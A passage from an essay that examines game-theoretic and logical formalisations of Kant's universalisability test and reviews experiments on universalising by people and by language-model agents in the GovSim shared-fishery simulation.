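The rule in the last row of the table is a compromise that scales only the extra contributions, meaning those beyond what each farmer would make in selfish play. In equilibrium, neither farmer would prefer to multiply both farmers' extra contributions by any factor, including zero. Multiplying by zero would return both to selfish play, so neither can end up worse off than under selfish play. This rule seems fairer than the others, but it takes the selfish outcome as its starting point, and that outcome already reflects which farmer needs the bank more.

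Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria*, prove that every efficient outcome in which all players contribute can be a multiplicative equilibrium, given suitable minimum contributions and a rule that scales only the part of each contribution above the minimum. If the minimum in the farmers' case is 1 unit for the large farm and 4 for the small one, the Kantian contributions are 5 each, and the payoffs are 27.5 for the large farm and −2.5 for the small one. The small farm's owner would be better off with no flood bank, but he accepts the outcome on Roemer's test because scaling both farmers' extra contributions up or down would make him even worse off.

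Sloev and Lianos regard this flexibility as an advantage. Kantian reasoning makes the outcome efficient, and society can choose the minimums separately, by a legitimate procedure and using whatever idea of fairness it prefers. This separation is reasonable if such a procedure exists. If the large farmer sets the minimums, both farmers can reason as perfect Kantians and the small farmer still loses, as did the tenants in the valley where three families owned all the land.

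Even without minimums, people have to decide what to scale. In *The Scale of Universalization in Multiplicative Kantian Equilibrium* (2026), Sloev and Lianos consider two countries that cut pollution, one more cheaply than the other. If both are selfish, the payoffs are about 1.50 for the country with lower costs and 1.80 for the other. If they scale the amount of pollution they cut, the payoffs are 2.19 and 1.83, respectively. If they scale the money they spend, each gets 2.03. Scaling either one is a natural way of "doing one's part". The farmers do not face this choice under the multiplicative rule, because their costs are quadratic, so doubling both contributions quadruples both costs.

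Sher raised the general objection in 2020. As Sloev and Lianos report the exchange, he argued that Kantian equilibrium needs more than facts about preferences, because somebody has to choose a morally privileged way of measuring actions. Roemer accepted that the results depend on the description, but replied that finding the relevant symmetry is part of the moral content of the model. His reply is fair, but it brings back the problem of relevant descriptions. The same contribution can be described in units of work or as a sum of money, and a person needs a view about fairness to choose between these descriptions before calculating.

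### Selfish neighbours

The choice of starting point also affects the outcome when only some people are Kantian. The two equal farmers get 6 each if both are selfish and 8 each if both are Kantian. If only one is Kantian, and she applies the multiplicative rule to everything both of them pay, she pays for about 3.2 units and gets about 5.2. Her selfish neighbour pays for 2 units and gets about 8.5, more than the 8 he would get by joining her.

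Sloev and Lianos show in a third paper, *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* (2026), that this exploitation disappears if she scales only the part of each contribution above the selfish level. Her neighbour's extra contribution is zero and stays zero at any scale, so only her own contribution would change. She therefore contributes the selfish amount, and both get 6. With another Kantian she can still reach 8. Unlike the villagers and water-savers in the threshold cases, she never has to add "if others cooperate" to her maxim. But she withdraws her extra contribution from a neighbour who is too poor to contribute more, just as she does from one who won't.

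Researchers also disagree about how Kantians would fare in the long run. Roemer claimed that Kantians drive selfish players to extinction in games of pure coordination. Laslier (2020), in *Do Kantians drive others to extinction*, uses an explicit model of evolution and finds that they do not always do so.

### Whether these models are Kantian

Alger and Weibull present the universalised payoff as an application of the categorical imperative, and Roemer says that his players take the action "one would desire to have universalized". But Kant asks what a person *can* will without contradiction, which is not supposed to depend on what she desires. Both models compare payoffs under different universal practices, so they are closer to Mill's reading of Kant, which appeals to bad consequences and which Korsgaard rejected. The difference matters for Parfit's segregationist hotel owner, who has the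 highest payoff when every hotel owner excludes Black travellers. He passes Roemer's test if the players are the hotel owners, and he fails Alger and Weibull's test only if he must choose a rule as though he might have been a traveller.

The models are also stricter than Kant's test in one respect. His test leaves people some choice about how much to help, but a fully Kantian player has to choose the best common action. An equal farmer whose Kantian contribution is 4 units would therefore be making a mistake by paying for 3.9.

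In another respect they demand less, because a person with a k below 1 will act wrongly if the gain is large enough. Suppose a borrower gets 6 from an honest loan and 10 from a false promise, but would get nothing if everyone in his position lied. He lies if 10(1 − k) exceeds 6, that is, if k is below 0.4. If the lie would bring him 100, he lies at any k below 0.94. Kant's command not to make false promises holds however large the sum is. Fosgerau and Weibull call k a preference parameter, which makes morality one of the things a person wants, whereas a categorical imperative binds people whatever they want.

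Roemer's theory avoids this last objection because it places morality in how people choose, not in what they want. Kant does the same by placing it in a condition on acceptable maxims. Both models also keep part of the practical reading of the test, since a player works out how her own purpose would fare if everyone acted as she does. The name "Kantian" is therefore reasonable for the thought experiment, but not for the account of why anyone should be guided by it. Roemer's players universalise because they share a situation and trust one another to do likewise. He says that selfish play is rational in a game played only once, with no history to support that trust, whereas Kant thought that the law still bound a person who could not count on anyone else.

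## Programs that test maxims by logical proof

Roemer, Alger and Weibull replaced Kant's test for contradiction with a comparison of payoffs, but researchers in formal logic have tried to keep Kant's test. A theorem prover is a program that derives conclusions from premises by fixed rules, and it can show that some statements contradict one another without ranking any outcomes. To test a borrower's false promise to repay, the program would take the borrower's maxim, add a law by which everyone acts on it, and search for a statement that it can both prove and disprove.

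### Powers's three machines

The simplest design checks only whether the maxim is consistent. Powers (2005), in *Deontological Machine Ethics*, noted that a machine could use such a test to sort acts into forbidden, permissible and obligatory, but that it might forbid only obviously contradictory maxims. It would miss the borrower's maxim, "Promise to repay, then keep the money", which produces a contradiction only if somebody adds the premise that lenders stop believing people who cheat them. Powers therefore considered giving the machine subsidiary maxims and "buttressing" rules.

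In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, Powers (2006) distinguished three ways the machine might reason. In the first, which he calls mere consistency, it deduces actions directly from facts. In the second, it uses commonsense practical reasoning, which relies on rules that have exceptions. In the third, coherency, it follows something like the logic of belief revision, which describes how to give up old beliefs when a new one conflicts with them.

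Premises that hold only in general are hard to give a program because ordinary logic is monotonic, meaning that a new premise never removes a conclusion. A person who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety can fly, but withdraws that conclusion on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. Powers thought that Kant's own supporting premises had exceptions too. McDonald (2022) reports his example in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*. Kant's premise that self-love serves to further life supports a general ban on suicide, but even Kant might allow a person to die to save loved ones.

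Belief revision seems to suit Kant's thought experiment best, because a person who imagines a universal law adds it to a picture of a world where not everybody follows it and has to work out what else would change.

### Principles from ethics, facts from observation

In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) propose writing ethical principles in logical notation and using machine learning only to find the facts to which the principles apply. They object to machines that learn their values only from human behaviour, because how people behave doesn't establish how they ought to behave. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, posted racist messages after Twitter users sent it some.

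Their generalisation principle, which they trace to the Formula of Universal Law, tests an action plan. This consists of an act and the reasons that the agent takes to justify it. In their example, a man steals a watch from an open display because he wants it and can get away with it. If C(a) stands for agent a's reasons and A(a) for his act, the plan passes only if

◇ₐP(∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

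Here P means "it is physically possible that", ◇ₐ means "a can rationally believe that", and the arrow means that x takes the reasons to justify the act. So the thief must be able to believe that everyone could have his plan while he still acted on it and his own reasons still applied. He can't, because shops would protect their watches and he would no longer get away with it.

Each plan thus yields what Kim and colleagues call a test proposition, and observation determines whether it is true. Researchers could ask shop owners how they would respond to widespread theft. A designer who wants an ambulance to use its siren on every trip to save time could find out whether drivers would start ignoring sirens. The test needs such observations to reach a verdict, but its principle does not come from them.

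Physical possibility is a weak requirement, though. No law of physics stops shopkeepers from leaving watches on open display while everyone steals them, so the theft fails the test only if "possible" means something like "to be expected". Even then, the formula tests only whether this agent's reasons would still apply. Once the cameras went up, a clumsy thief couldn't rationally believe he would get away with it, but a former camera installer perhaps could. The principle would then forbid the theft to the clumsy thief but allow it to the installer.

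Hooker and Kim's *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2019) discusses a programmer's version of the tailored maxim. Suppose the ambulance software contains a separate instruction for each pair of locations and hour of the day, such as using the siren for a non-emergency trip from X to Y between 9 and 10 am. Each instruction applies so rarely that other drivers would never notice if everyone followed it, so each passes the test. Hooker and Kim answer, much as O'Neill did, that the designer must test the general plan behind the instructions, which is to use the siren whenever it saves time. This is good advice for an honest designer, but the formula does not identify the general plan.

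In a workshop paper in *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024), Hooker denies that exceptions require a non-monotonic logic, because the principle applies to an act together with its rationale, and a different context therefore gives a different plan to test. For example, Hooker and Kim defend the office workers in Amsterdam who told the police that they did not know where Anne Frank's family was. The workers lied to avoid tipping off the police, and they would have succeeded even if everyone told such lies and the police believed none of them.

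Hooker's reply deals with exceptions to moral rules, but Powers was worried about exceptions to the supporting premises. Hooker adds that test propositions need to state only the outcome of a reasoning process. In that case, somebody else has to work out how shopkeepers, drivers or lenders would respond.

### McDonald's objections

McDonald doubts that a machine could do this reasoning. He argues that, to apply the formula, it would need some understanding of what is rational to believe and of what people think justifies their actions, and would have to imagine a world in which everyone had the same plan. His 2022 claim that no machine could begin to do this is out of date, because current language models readily describe how shops would react to universal theft. But he is still right that Kim and colleagues assume this ability without explaining it.

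He also objects that their principle covers only contradictions in conception. If everyone had a plan of ignoring people in need, each person could still act on it, so the plan passes, though Kant thought that nobody could will such a world. Kim and colleagues have two further principles. The first requires an agent to choose, among the acts that the other principles allow, one that it can rationally believe maximises total utility. The second forbids plans that interfere with another agent's ethical plans without informed consent.

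McDonald argues that the three principles together still allow wrongs. In a case he calls Veer, everyone owns a self-driving car and has agreed that, when a crash seems inevitable, a car may swerve into a smaller number of pedestrians to save the people inside. The practice is possible for everyone, it maximises utility and everyone consented to it, but McDonald thinks it uses the pedestrians who are killed as mere means. That is debatable, because each of them accepted the same risk in exchange for the same protection. The practice would be much worse if some pedestrians were too poor to own a car and had agreed to nothing, but then the principle about interference would probably condemn it.

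His remedy is to add the Formula of Humanity, but he doubts that a computer could tell who counts as a person or when someone treats a person as a mere means. Lindner and Bentzen had published a formal version of that formula in 2018, using models of cause and effect. The research plan *Safety without alignment* (2023) starts instead from Alan Gewirth's principle that agents must respect other people's rights to freedom and well-being as well as their own, and builds on a formal proof of that principle.

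### Singh's theorem prover

Kim and colleagues borrow logical notation without defining a system of deduction, so a program could not derive anything from their formula as it stands. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, wrote code that runs. She used Isabelle/HOL, an interactive theorem prover, and dyadic deontic logic, in which the basic moral statement is O{A|B}, "A is obligatory in context B". To an existing library for this logic she added about 100 lines. These treat a maxim as a circumstance C, an act A and a goal G, and define the test as follows:

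- A person wills a maxim if, in every possible world where C holds, she does A.
- The maxim is effective if G comes about exactly when she wills it.
- The maxim is not universalisable if it would not be effective when everyone willed it.
- If a well-formed maxim is not universalisable, it is prohibited.

The test follows Korsgaard's practical reading of contradiction. Singh found that it led to contradictions, so she restricted it to well-formed maxims. "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast" is badly formed, because the circumstance already contains the act and the goal. A companion program called Nitpick then found a model with one possible world and two people in which all the axioms held, which showed that the restricted test was consistent.

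Singh reports three verdicts. Lying is prohibited, given that nobody believes a statement that everyone makes falsely. Joking is permissible, because a joke works even if nobody believes it. Lying to the murderer at the door is permissible if, as Korsgaard assumes, he doesn't know you have recognised him.

The printed proofs support these verdicts less well than they seem to. The proof about lying lists a definition of lying and the fact about trust among its assumptions, but none of its steps uses either. The cause appears to be the formula for a well-formed maxim. Singh means that the circumstance (C) must not guarantee the act (A) or the goal. As printed, the formula requires "if C, then A" to be false in every possible world, and in ordinary logic that happens only when C is true and A is false. So a person with a well-formed maxim doesn't act on it in any world. Nobody can then describe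 a case in which everyone wills the maxim, so the claim that it would be ineffective in such a case is true by default, and the test prohibits the maxim.

By this reasoning the test prohibits every well-formed maxim, including the joker's. A proof that joking is permissible would then have to rely on conflicting assumptions, and Singh's proof does not use the Formula of Universal Law. She also notes that her proof about the murderer does not use the commonsense facts she took from Korsgaard. She could easily correct the formula by requiring only that C does not guarantee A in *all* worlds, but she would then have to redo the proofs.

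She also tested how faithful the system was to Kant. Her eight tests include whether obligations ever conflict and whether the system can prohibit both conventional acts, such as promising falsely, and natural acts, such as killing. The underlying logic without her additions passed none, an earlier formalisation by Moshe Kroy passed two, and hers passed all eight. But she checked the system against these tests while developing it. The tests also don't check whether a harmless maxim passes, so they could not reveal this fault.

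Singh chose Kant partly because his test seems to need less data than adding up consequences does. It represents an act the same way whether the act affects one person or a million. However, a person must still supply the maxim and the background facts. In her example, a drone has to decide whether to bomb a weapons factory next to a hospital. Before the prover can start, something has to turn the situation into a maxim, in which the circumstance is being at war, the act is bombing the factory and the goal is an early peace. It also has to decide whether the maxim should include the hospital. Singh leaves both steps to future work.

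### Olson's logic of willing

In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) objects that Singh's definition of effectiveness does not capture where the contradiction comes from, and instead derives the contradiction from rules about rational willing. The resulting system, the Formula of the Universal Law Logic, evaluates an act together with its purpose, so cutting open a willing patient to save her can pass, while cutting someone open to take her job fails. A program with the rule "do not harm" would need an exception for surgeons.

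A maxim has the form For(act, purpose). In Olson's main example, Karli wants to travel and considers making her friend Jan a false promise to repay a loan:

For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli))

A substitution turns this into a law. It replaces the agent's name, and any other name in the purpose, with a variable that covers everyone or everything of that kind. It replaces any remaining name in the act with "some". The law is then that whoever wills the purpose does the act:

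∀a₁ (Wills(a₁, HasTravelMoney(a₁)) → ∃a₂ Does(a₁, falsePromise(a₂)))

Under the law, everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to somebody. The law refers to "somebody" rather than Jan because any lender would do. If Karli had instead aimed to be hired ahead of Jan, the law would have covered every rival.

Olson leaves circumstances out of the maxim so that people cannot tailor it. As a result, the hungry man in the baker's shop cannot include his poverty as a circumstance. If his purpose is simply to have bread, his maxim yields the same law as the well-fed shoplifter's. He can distinguish himself only by giving a different purpose, such as staying alive.

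Five of Olson's rules do most of the work:

| Rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whoever wills something does not will its opposite |
| Implication | If p implies q, whoever wills p also wills q |
| Necessity | Willing anything requires certain facts, such as being alive |
| Action | Acting on a maxim involves doing the act and willing the purpose |
| Means | Acting on a maxim implies that the act causes the purpose |

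To test a maxim, one takes a consistent set of background facts and adds the assumptions that the agent wills the law and that she wills the maxim. If a contradiction follows, the maxim is impermissible. The contradiction is therefore between two acts of will, as it is for Kleingeld, although Olson adopts Korsgaard's practical reading.

The proof about Karli's promise needs three background facts. Somebody else wills to have travel money. A promise brings in travel money only if the lender believes it. Lenders believe promises only if nobody makes false ones. It then runs as follows:

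1. Karli wills the law. Since somebody else wills to have travel money, the law implies that somebody makes a false promise, so by the implication rule Karli wills this too.
2. If anybody makes a false promise, no lender believes promises. So Karli wills that no lender believe promises.
3. If no lender believes promises, promises don't bring in money. So Karli wills that her own promise not bring her money.
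4. By the consistency rule, she therefore does not will that it bring her money.
5. She also wills to act on her maxim, which by the means rule implies that her promise brings her money. So she does will that it bring her money.

The last two steps contradict each other, so the maxim is impermissible.

In the murder proof, Karli kills the other candidate for a job to get it and hold it securely. The background facts are that murder achieves this only if nobody murders the murderer, and that somebody else wants to be hired ahead of Karli. Under the universal law, that person murders Karli, so she wills both that the murder she commits secure the job and that it not secure it.

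In the third proof, Karli never helps anyone, to have time for leisure. Everyone wants leisure, so under the law nobody helps anybody. Olson assumes that nobody can stay alive without help. Karli therefore wills that she not be alive, but by the necessity rule she also wills that she be alive.

Olson sorts duties by the content of the contradiction. If the agent wills both that her act cause her purpose and that it not do so, the contradiction is in conception and the duty is perfect, as with the false promise and the murder. If the contradiction concerns something that all willing requires, such as being alive, it is a contradiction in the will and the duty is imperfect. Karli must therefore help somebody at some time, but she may choose whom and when.

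### Honest promises in a world with one liar

Olson's proof about the false promise would work without the universal law. By the action rule, acting on the maxim involves making a false promise. Karli wills to act on the maxim, so she wills that there be a false promise, her own, and steps 2 to 5 follow. Under the proof's assumptions, one lie, even hers, is enough to make every lender disbelieve every promise. Nobody could then ever get money by a false promise, whereas Kant's example depends on people succeeding at this.

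Suppose Karli intends to repay Jan, but a stranger in another city has made one false promise. The facts then imply that no lender believes any promise, so Karli's honest promise will not bring her money. This alone makes her maxim impermissible. Olson's proofs apply the implication rule to implications that hold because of the background facts, and in ordinary logic an implication holds whenever its second part is true. So anyone who wills anything wills every background fact, and Karli wills that her promise not bring her money. By the means rule, she also wills that it bring her money.

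This would condemn any act that happens not to work. A visitor who presses a doorbell to be let in, not knowing that it is broken, would also be acting impermissibly. If the facts include both the liar and somebody who got a loan by promising to repay it, as they would in a real economy, they contradict one another and the test cannot begin.

Olson acknowledges that the problem arises because promising survives occasional lies, which a logic with only "all" and "some" cannot express, and plans to add "few" and "most". The honest promise would then pass, but the false promise would fail only if enough people had the same purpose. Suppose that 1,000 people borrow money each year, and that lenders stop believing promises once more than 100 are false. If 400 people borrow to pay their rent, a law of false promises to get rent money would destroy lenders' trust, and the maxim would fail. If only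 three people borrow to restore a yacht, lenders would still believe promises, and the maxim of lying to restore a yacht would pass, so the test would favour the rich in this example. (Lenders could prevent this by asking what the money was for.) Parfit's rarity objection therefore applies to rare purposes, even though Olson has left circumstances out of the maxim.

### An agent who needs no help

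Suppose that Robin can stay alive without anyone's help and adopts the maxim of never helping. The fact that nobody survives without help must now exclude him. Under the law nobody helps Robin, but it no longer follows that he is not alive, so Olson's proof stops there. This result is to be expected, because Kant's argument relies on the agent's own needs.

The rules still yield a contradiction by another route. Jan wants leisure, as everyone does, so by the necessity rule she is alive, and therefore somebody is helping her. Robin wills this, as he wills every fact, but he also wills a law under which nobody helps her. His maxim therefore fails because of Jan's need, which most people would consider a better reason than his own need. But only the rule that he wills whatever is true commits Robin to willing that someone help Jan, and that rule also commits him to willing all her illnesses.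 If nobody needed help and nobody was giving any, his maxim would pass.

The background fact about help is also too strong. Olson supports it by noting that people need care as infants and doctors when they are ill. This shows that everyone has needed help and may need it again, but the formula implies that everyone alive is receiving it. The logic has no tenses, so it cannot distinguish the care Karli had as a baby from the help she may need next year. Herman needed only the weaker claim that no human being can guarantee she will always manage alone. Kant even allowed that humanity could survive if nobody helped anyone. If Olson's stronger fact were true, the world of the universal law would have no living inhabitants, and the maxim ought to fail as a contradiction in conception.

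### A candidate with bodyguards

In the murder case, suppose that Karli hires enough bodyguards that no rival can kill her. Adding this fact does not help her pass the test. Olson's rules for deriving a contradiction are monotonic, so the original proof remains valid, and under the law a rival still murders her. The new fact only creates a second contradiction, because Karli now wills both that a rival murder her and that nobody do so.

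This happens because the law describes successful murders. If we rewrite the act as *trying* to murder one's rivals, then under the law a rival tries to kill Karli and her bodyguards stop him. Nothing then implies that her own attempt fails to secure the job, so Olson's contradiction does not arise, though it still does for a candidate without bodyguards. The choice between "murder" and "try to murder" therefore decides whether a person can get a different verdict by hiring bodyguards. Paid protection also changed the verdict for the thief with high walls and armed guards, who could still achieve his purpose under a universal law of theft.

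### Which facts survive the law

These variations lead to a more general problem. Suppose Karli goes running to get fit, and one of the background facts is that Jan, who also wants to get fit, swims and never runs. The law that everyone who wants to get fit runs is therefore false. Karli wills this law, but she also wills every fact, including the fact that the law is false, so going for a run is impermissible.

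The same derivation condemns a maxim whenever at least one person with the same purpose does not already follow it. As the description of the world becomes more complete, fewer maxims pass, until the only ones left are those that everyone with the relevant purpose already follows. The maxim of Parfit's segregationist hotel owner would pass, because every hotel owner around him already does the same, but the maxim of the first owner to admit Black travellers would fail.

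Olson could restrict the implication rule to implications that are true by logic alone. That would save the runner's maxim from rejection, but it would also block all three of Olson's proofs, because they depend on facts about lenders, rivals and survival. It would be better to separate the facts that still hold in the world of the universal law from those that the law replaces. The program should keep the fact that lenders learn from being cheated and drop the fact that Jan never runs. This is close to Powers's third view, on which the machine revises its beliefs when it adds a new one. The program would then need a policy for facts that are harder to classify, such as who owns the land or who can afford bodyguards.

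Olson's way of sorting duties also needs fixing, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. Once a prover has found that Karli wills and does not will that her promise bring her money, it can also derive that she wills both to be alive and not to be alive. Her false promise then meets Olson's definitions of both a contradiction in conception and a contradiction in the will. A program could still sort duties by checking which contradiction it reached without using the principle that anything follows from a contradiction, but Olson's definitions don't require this check.

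Permissible maxims are difficult for any program based on Olson's test. If a contradiction follows from the premises, a long enough search will find it. But results that Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 imply that no procedure can always confirm the absence of a contradiction when there is none. Olson treats a maxim as impermissible unless one can prove it permissible, so a program that stopped searching after an hour would forbid some harmless acts. Nitpick, which Singh used, partly solves this problem, because a single small model in which all the statements hold is enough to prove that they are consistent.

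### The description of the act

Olson assumes that somebody has already stated the maxim, and calls this a sincere limitation. If Karli's maxim were to "destroy a collection of cells" instead of to murder Jan, the description would be true but the logic might permit the act. Under the resulting law, everyone who wants to be hired ahead of a rival would destroy a collection of cells, which a person can do by scratching an elbow. Nobody would have to kill Karli, so she could still achieve her purpose. Olson concedes that choosing the right description probably still requires moral judgement, as Herman and O'Neill argued, and plans to explore their solutions. The logic therefore reduces the moral knowledge that a programmer has to supply, but Karli's maxim fails only if somebody has first described her killing of Jan as murder.

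## Experiments on universalising by people and by language models

A theorem prover can test a maxim only after somebody has put the act into words, but people and language models can do this themselves. Researchers can therefore study whether people and models universalise on their own and whether doing so changes how they act. Much of this research, on both people and models, concerns overfishing.

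### How people judge a fisherman with a better hook

In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020), Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues told volunteers about a lake where 20 holidaymakers fish. A new hook would let each of them catch far more. If fewer than three people use it, the fish are unaffected, but if more than seven do, the fish will die out by the end of the summer. A man called John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will.

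In one version of the story, none of the others wants to use the hook. In the other, all 19 would like to use it but have decided not to because they worry about the fish. John does no harm in either version, and no rule forbids the hook. Even so, 76% of volunteers found his act acceptable when nobody else was interested, but only 44% did when everybody was. Results were similar for stories about mushrooms, birds, rabbits and clams.

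People who judged John by the actual effects of his act would have treated the two versions alike. But the volunteers might have taken the others' restraint as a sign that the community disapproved of the hook. Levine and colleagues therefore wrote a pair of stories in which the others avoid the hook only because they are committed to traditional fishing, and don't know that it could wipe out the fish. John's act was acceptable to 51% of volunteers when more than five users would destroy the fish, and to 93% when any number of people could use the hook safely.

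The question that fits these answers is "What if everyone felt free to do that?", which is close to Pogge's version of Kant's test. Levine and colleagues put it into a formula for the probability that a person finds an act acceptable:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β))

Here n is the number of people who would do the act if they felt free to, and U(n) is how well things go when n people do it. τ measures how much this comparison matters to the person judging, and β measures a general leaning towards approval or disapproval. For example, if U is 0 when the fish survive and −1 when they die out, with τ = 2 and β = −1, the formula gives a probability of 73% when few people want the hook and 27% when many do. A person who considers only what John's own hook will do compares U(0) with U(1), which are equal, so the probability is 73% in both cases.

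To test the formula in more detail, Levine and colleagues asked each volunteer about six levels of interest, from 0 to 19 other people. Some volunteers read that the fish would start to die at about four users, and others at about ten. Of the 350 people whose answers counted, 55% always accepted John's act and 18% always rejected it. The remaining 27% changed their answers, and their approval fell most sharply at the point where the fish in their own story would start to die. Levine and colleagues fitted the formula only to this group, and it fits them well. The formula describes how people judge when they universalise, and most of these volunteers showed no sign of doing so.

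### Whose losses count

Another experiment separates the agent's interests from everyone else's. John now runs a motorised tour boat, and a new engine oil would increase his profits. The fishermen could use the oil too, but if they all did, it would kill the fish. John would lose nothing if the fish died, because his passengers come for the ride.

His act would pass the test on Korsgaard's practical reading, because his purpose succeeds even if everyone uses the oil. In a separate group of volunteers, 90% agreed that universal use would not make him less likely to achieve his goal, and 88% thought he would be no worse off. But among the volunteers who judged his act, 71% accepted it when few fishermen wanted the oil and 42% accepted it when many did.

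So when people universalise, they seem to count the losses of everyone affected. This is the only one of the experiments in which the agents differ in what they stand to lose, and John is in much the same position as the secure man who can happily will a law of non-help. The volunteers' way of judging would rule out that man's maxim, and probably that of Parfit's hotel owner too. This suggests that Parfit and Scanlon, who consider everyone affected, are closer to ordinary moral thinking, though it does not settle what Kant's test requires. The experiment cannot show whether people add up everyone's welfare or ask what everyone could agree to. The review *Contractualist Moral Cognition* favours agreement, and groups universalising with "virtual bargaining", in which people imagine the deal they would reach if they negotiated.

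### Children and the limits of the evidence

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who divided moral development into six stages, thought people reached universal principles only at the last stage, and usually only after studying philosophy. Levine and colleagues tested 191 children aged 4 to 11 with a simpler story, in which Jimmy wants to take a stone for his collection from a path that the other children like to walk on. In one version nobody else wants a stone, and in the other all the children want one but have left the stones alone to keep the path.

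The children were slightly more likely to approve when only Jimmy wanted a stone, and the difference did not depend on their age. Of the 180 who heard two stories, one of each kind, 143 gave the same answer to both, 26 changed their answer in the direction that universalising predicts, and 11 changed it in the opposite direction. Levine and colleagues advise caution because they could not check the children's understanding as thoroughly as the adults'.

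Levine and colleagues also excluded many adults who failed questions about the story, including 394 of 1,000 people in the first hook experiment and half of the 700 who judged six levels of interest. They had a good reason, because anyone who suspects that others will copy John has an ordinary worry about consequences and need not be universalising. But the exclusions mean that the results come from people who are good at accepting artificial assumptions.

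The volunteers also judged someone else's act, so the experiments don't show whether people who condemn John would leave the hook in the box themselves. The story told them the threshold and how many people were interested, while Horkheimer's mill owner has no such figures and has money at stake. The experiments don't solve the problem of relevant descriptions either. Levine and colleagues ask how people know that the rule to universalise is "everybody may use the hook" and not "everybody named John may use the hook".

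### A lake shared by language models

Researchers have measured how language models behave, at least in simulation. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, in which five copies of a model play fishermen who share a lake. The lake starts with 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, then learn what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fish population collapses. Otherwise, the simulation ends after 12 months. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, they can keep fishing for the whole year.

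Piatti and colleagues also wrote two mathematically equivalent versions, one about a pasture and one about a polluted river. They tested 15 models, most of which ruined the resource within a month or two. The best, GPT-4o, kept it from collapsing for the full year in 53% of runs across the three versions.

They then added a sentence to each agent's memory to make the agent universalise. In the lake version, the sentence says that "if everyone fishes more than F tons, the lake population will shrink next month". The simulation fills in F, which is 10 when the lake is full. On average, the sentence made the resource last four months longer.

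Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the lake experiment with three runs for each model and added some newer models. Both teams found that the sentence had a large effect on several models that had failed without it. The table gives the average number of months the lake survived, out of 12.

| Model | Piatti and colleagues: without → with the sentence | Curvo and colleagues: without → with the sentence |
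|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 → 4.4 | 1.0 → 6.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.0 → 8.0 | 2.0 → 12.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 → 8.0 | 1.0 → 12.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | not tested | 1.0 → 12.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 → 12.0 | 12.0 → 12.0 |

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their failures are mainly of historical interest. The experiment still illustrates how hard it is to isolate universalising.

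### A moral principle or a useful number?

The added sentence prompts the agent to imagine everyone acting alike, but it also states the largest catch the lake can sustain. Even without thinking about anyone else, an agent could use that number to protect its own future income, which every agent is instructed to maximise over the long run.

GPT-4o's results suggest that the number matters a great deal. Without the sentence, its agents already kept the fish stock from collapsing, but they were too cautious, and each caught about 71 tons over the year. With the sentence, each caught about 117 tons, close to the maximum of 120. Curvo and colleagues found almost the same increase. A reliable figure for the safe limit would lead overcautious fishermen to catch more, which an appeal to restraint would hardly do.

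Piatti and colleagues explain the effect in a similar way. They think most models failed because they could not work out the long-term effects of greedy choices. In separate tests, the models that were better at calculating the sustainable catch also kept the resource alive for longer. Comparing agents given the full sentence with agents given neither part does not show whether universalising adds anything to the number. To find out, one could give some agents only the number and others only the question "What if everybody did that?".

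The wording of the task also mattered. With the universalising sentence, Llama-3-70B sustained the lake and the river for the full year in every run, but its pasture still collapsed after one month. Curvo and colleagues wrote a version about a shared house in which the agents have to remove rubbish before it makes the house unlivable. The mathematics is the same, and this version had no universalising sentence, yet most of the models that had emptied the lake kept the house livable for the full year, including Llama-2-13B, which the sentence had not helped at all. The agents sometimes proposed taking turns with the rubbish, as people do with household chores, but never proposed taking turns at fishing.

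Even as a moral principle, the sentence would settle a question that unequal agents disagree about, because it sets the same limit for everyone. This is fair in the simulation because all the fishermen are alike. If one had six children to feed and another had a second income, a limit of 10 tons each would still protect the lake, but the first could object to it, as the small farmer objected to the flood bank.

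### A selfish newcomer and mixed groups

Piatti and colleagues also tested what happens when one agent does not cooperate. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle on a sustainable routine. A fifth then joined them, with instructions to make money, break rules if necessary and not care whether any fish were left. Across the three versions of the simulation, the resource lasted the year in 33% of runs, down from 53%, and survived an average of 6.6 months, down from 9.3.

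The lake survived in every run, but the pasture and the river never lasted the year, even though the original agents had been told that they cared about their village and its people. The averages obscure this sharp difference. In one lake example, the newcomer took a great deal at first and cut back after the others talked to him.

None of these agents had the universalising sentence, so the experiment shows how fragile their cooperation was, but not how universalisers respond to a cheat. The sentence might not have saved them anyway. Suppose four agents always take the stated limit, which is the most that everyone could safely take, and the newcomer takes 30 tons whenever he can. In the first month the five take 70 tons, and the remaining 30 grow to 60. The limit is now 6 tons each, so the four take 24, the newcomer takes 30, and the remaining 6 grow to 12. In the third month he can empty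 the lake.

To keep the lake full, they would have to take only 5 tons each from the start and let the newcomer take his 30. Forschler's villagers face the same choice with their sandbags.

Something like this happened when Curvo and colleagues put different models in one group, again without the universalising sentence. GPT-4o-mini takes too much in the first month, while DeepSeek-V3 fishes sustainably. The results depended on how many there were of each:

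| DeepSeek-V3 agents | GPT-4o-mini agents | Average survival (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.3 |

In the group with a single GPT-4o-mini agent, the DeepSeek agents took less than their share when the fish stock needed to recover, and persuaded the other agent to cut back. With three or more heavy fishers, the stock had usually collapsed before the agents could discuss it. Capable partners did not always prevent collapse. Four GPT-4-turbo agents would have sustained the stock for the year by themselves, but with one GPT-4o-mini agent added to the group, it lasted only 3.7 months on average.

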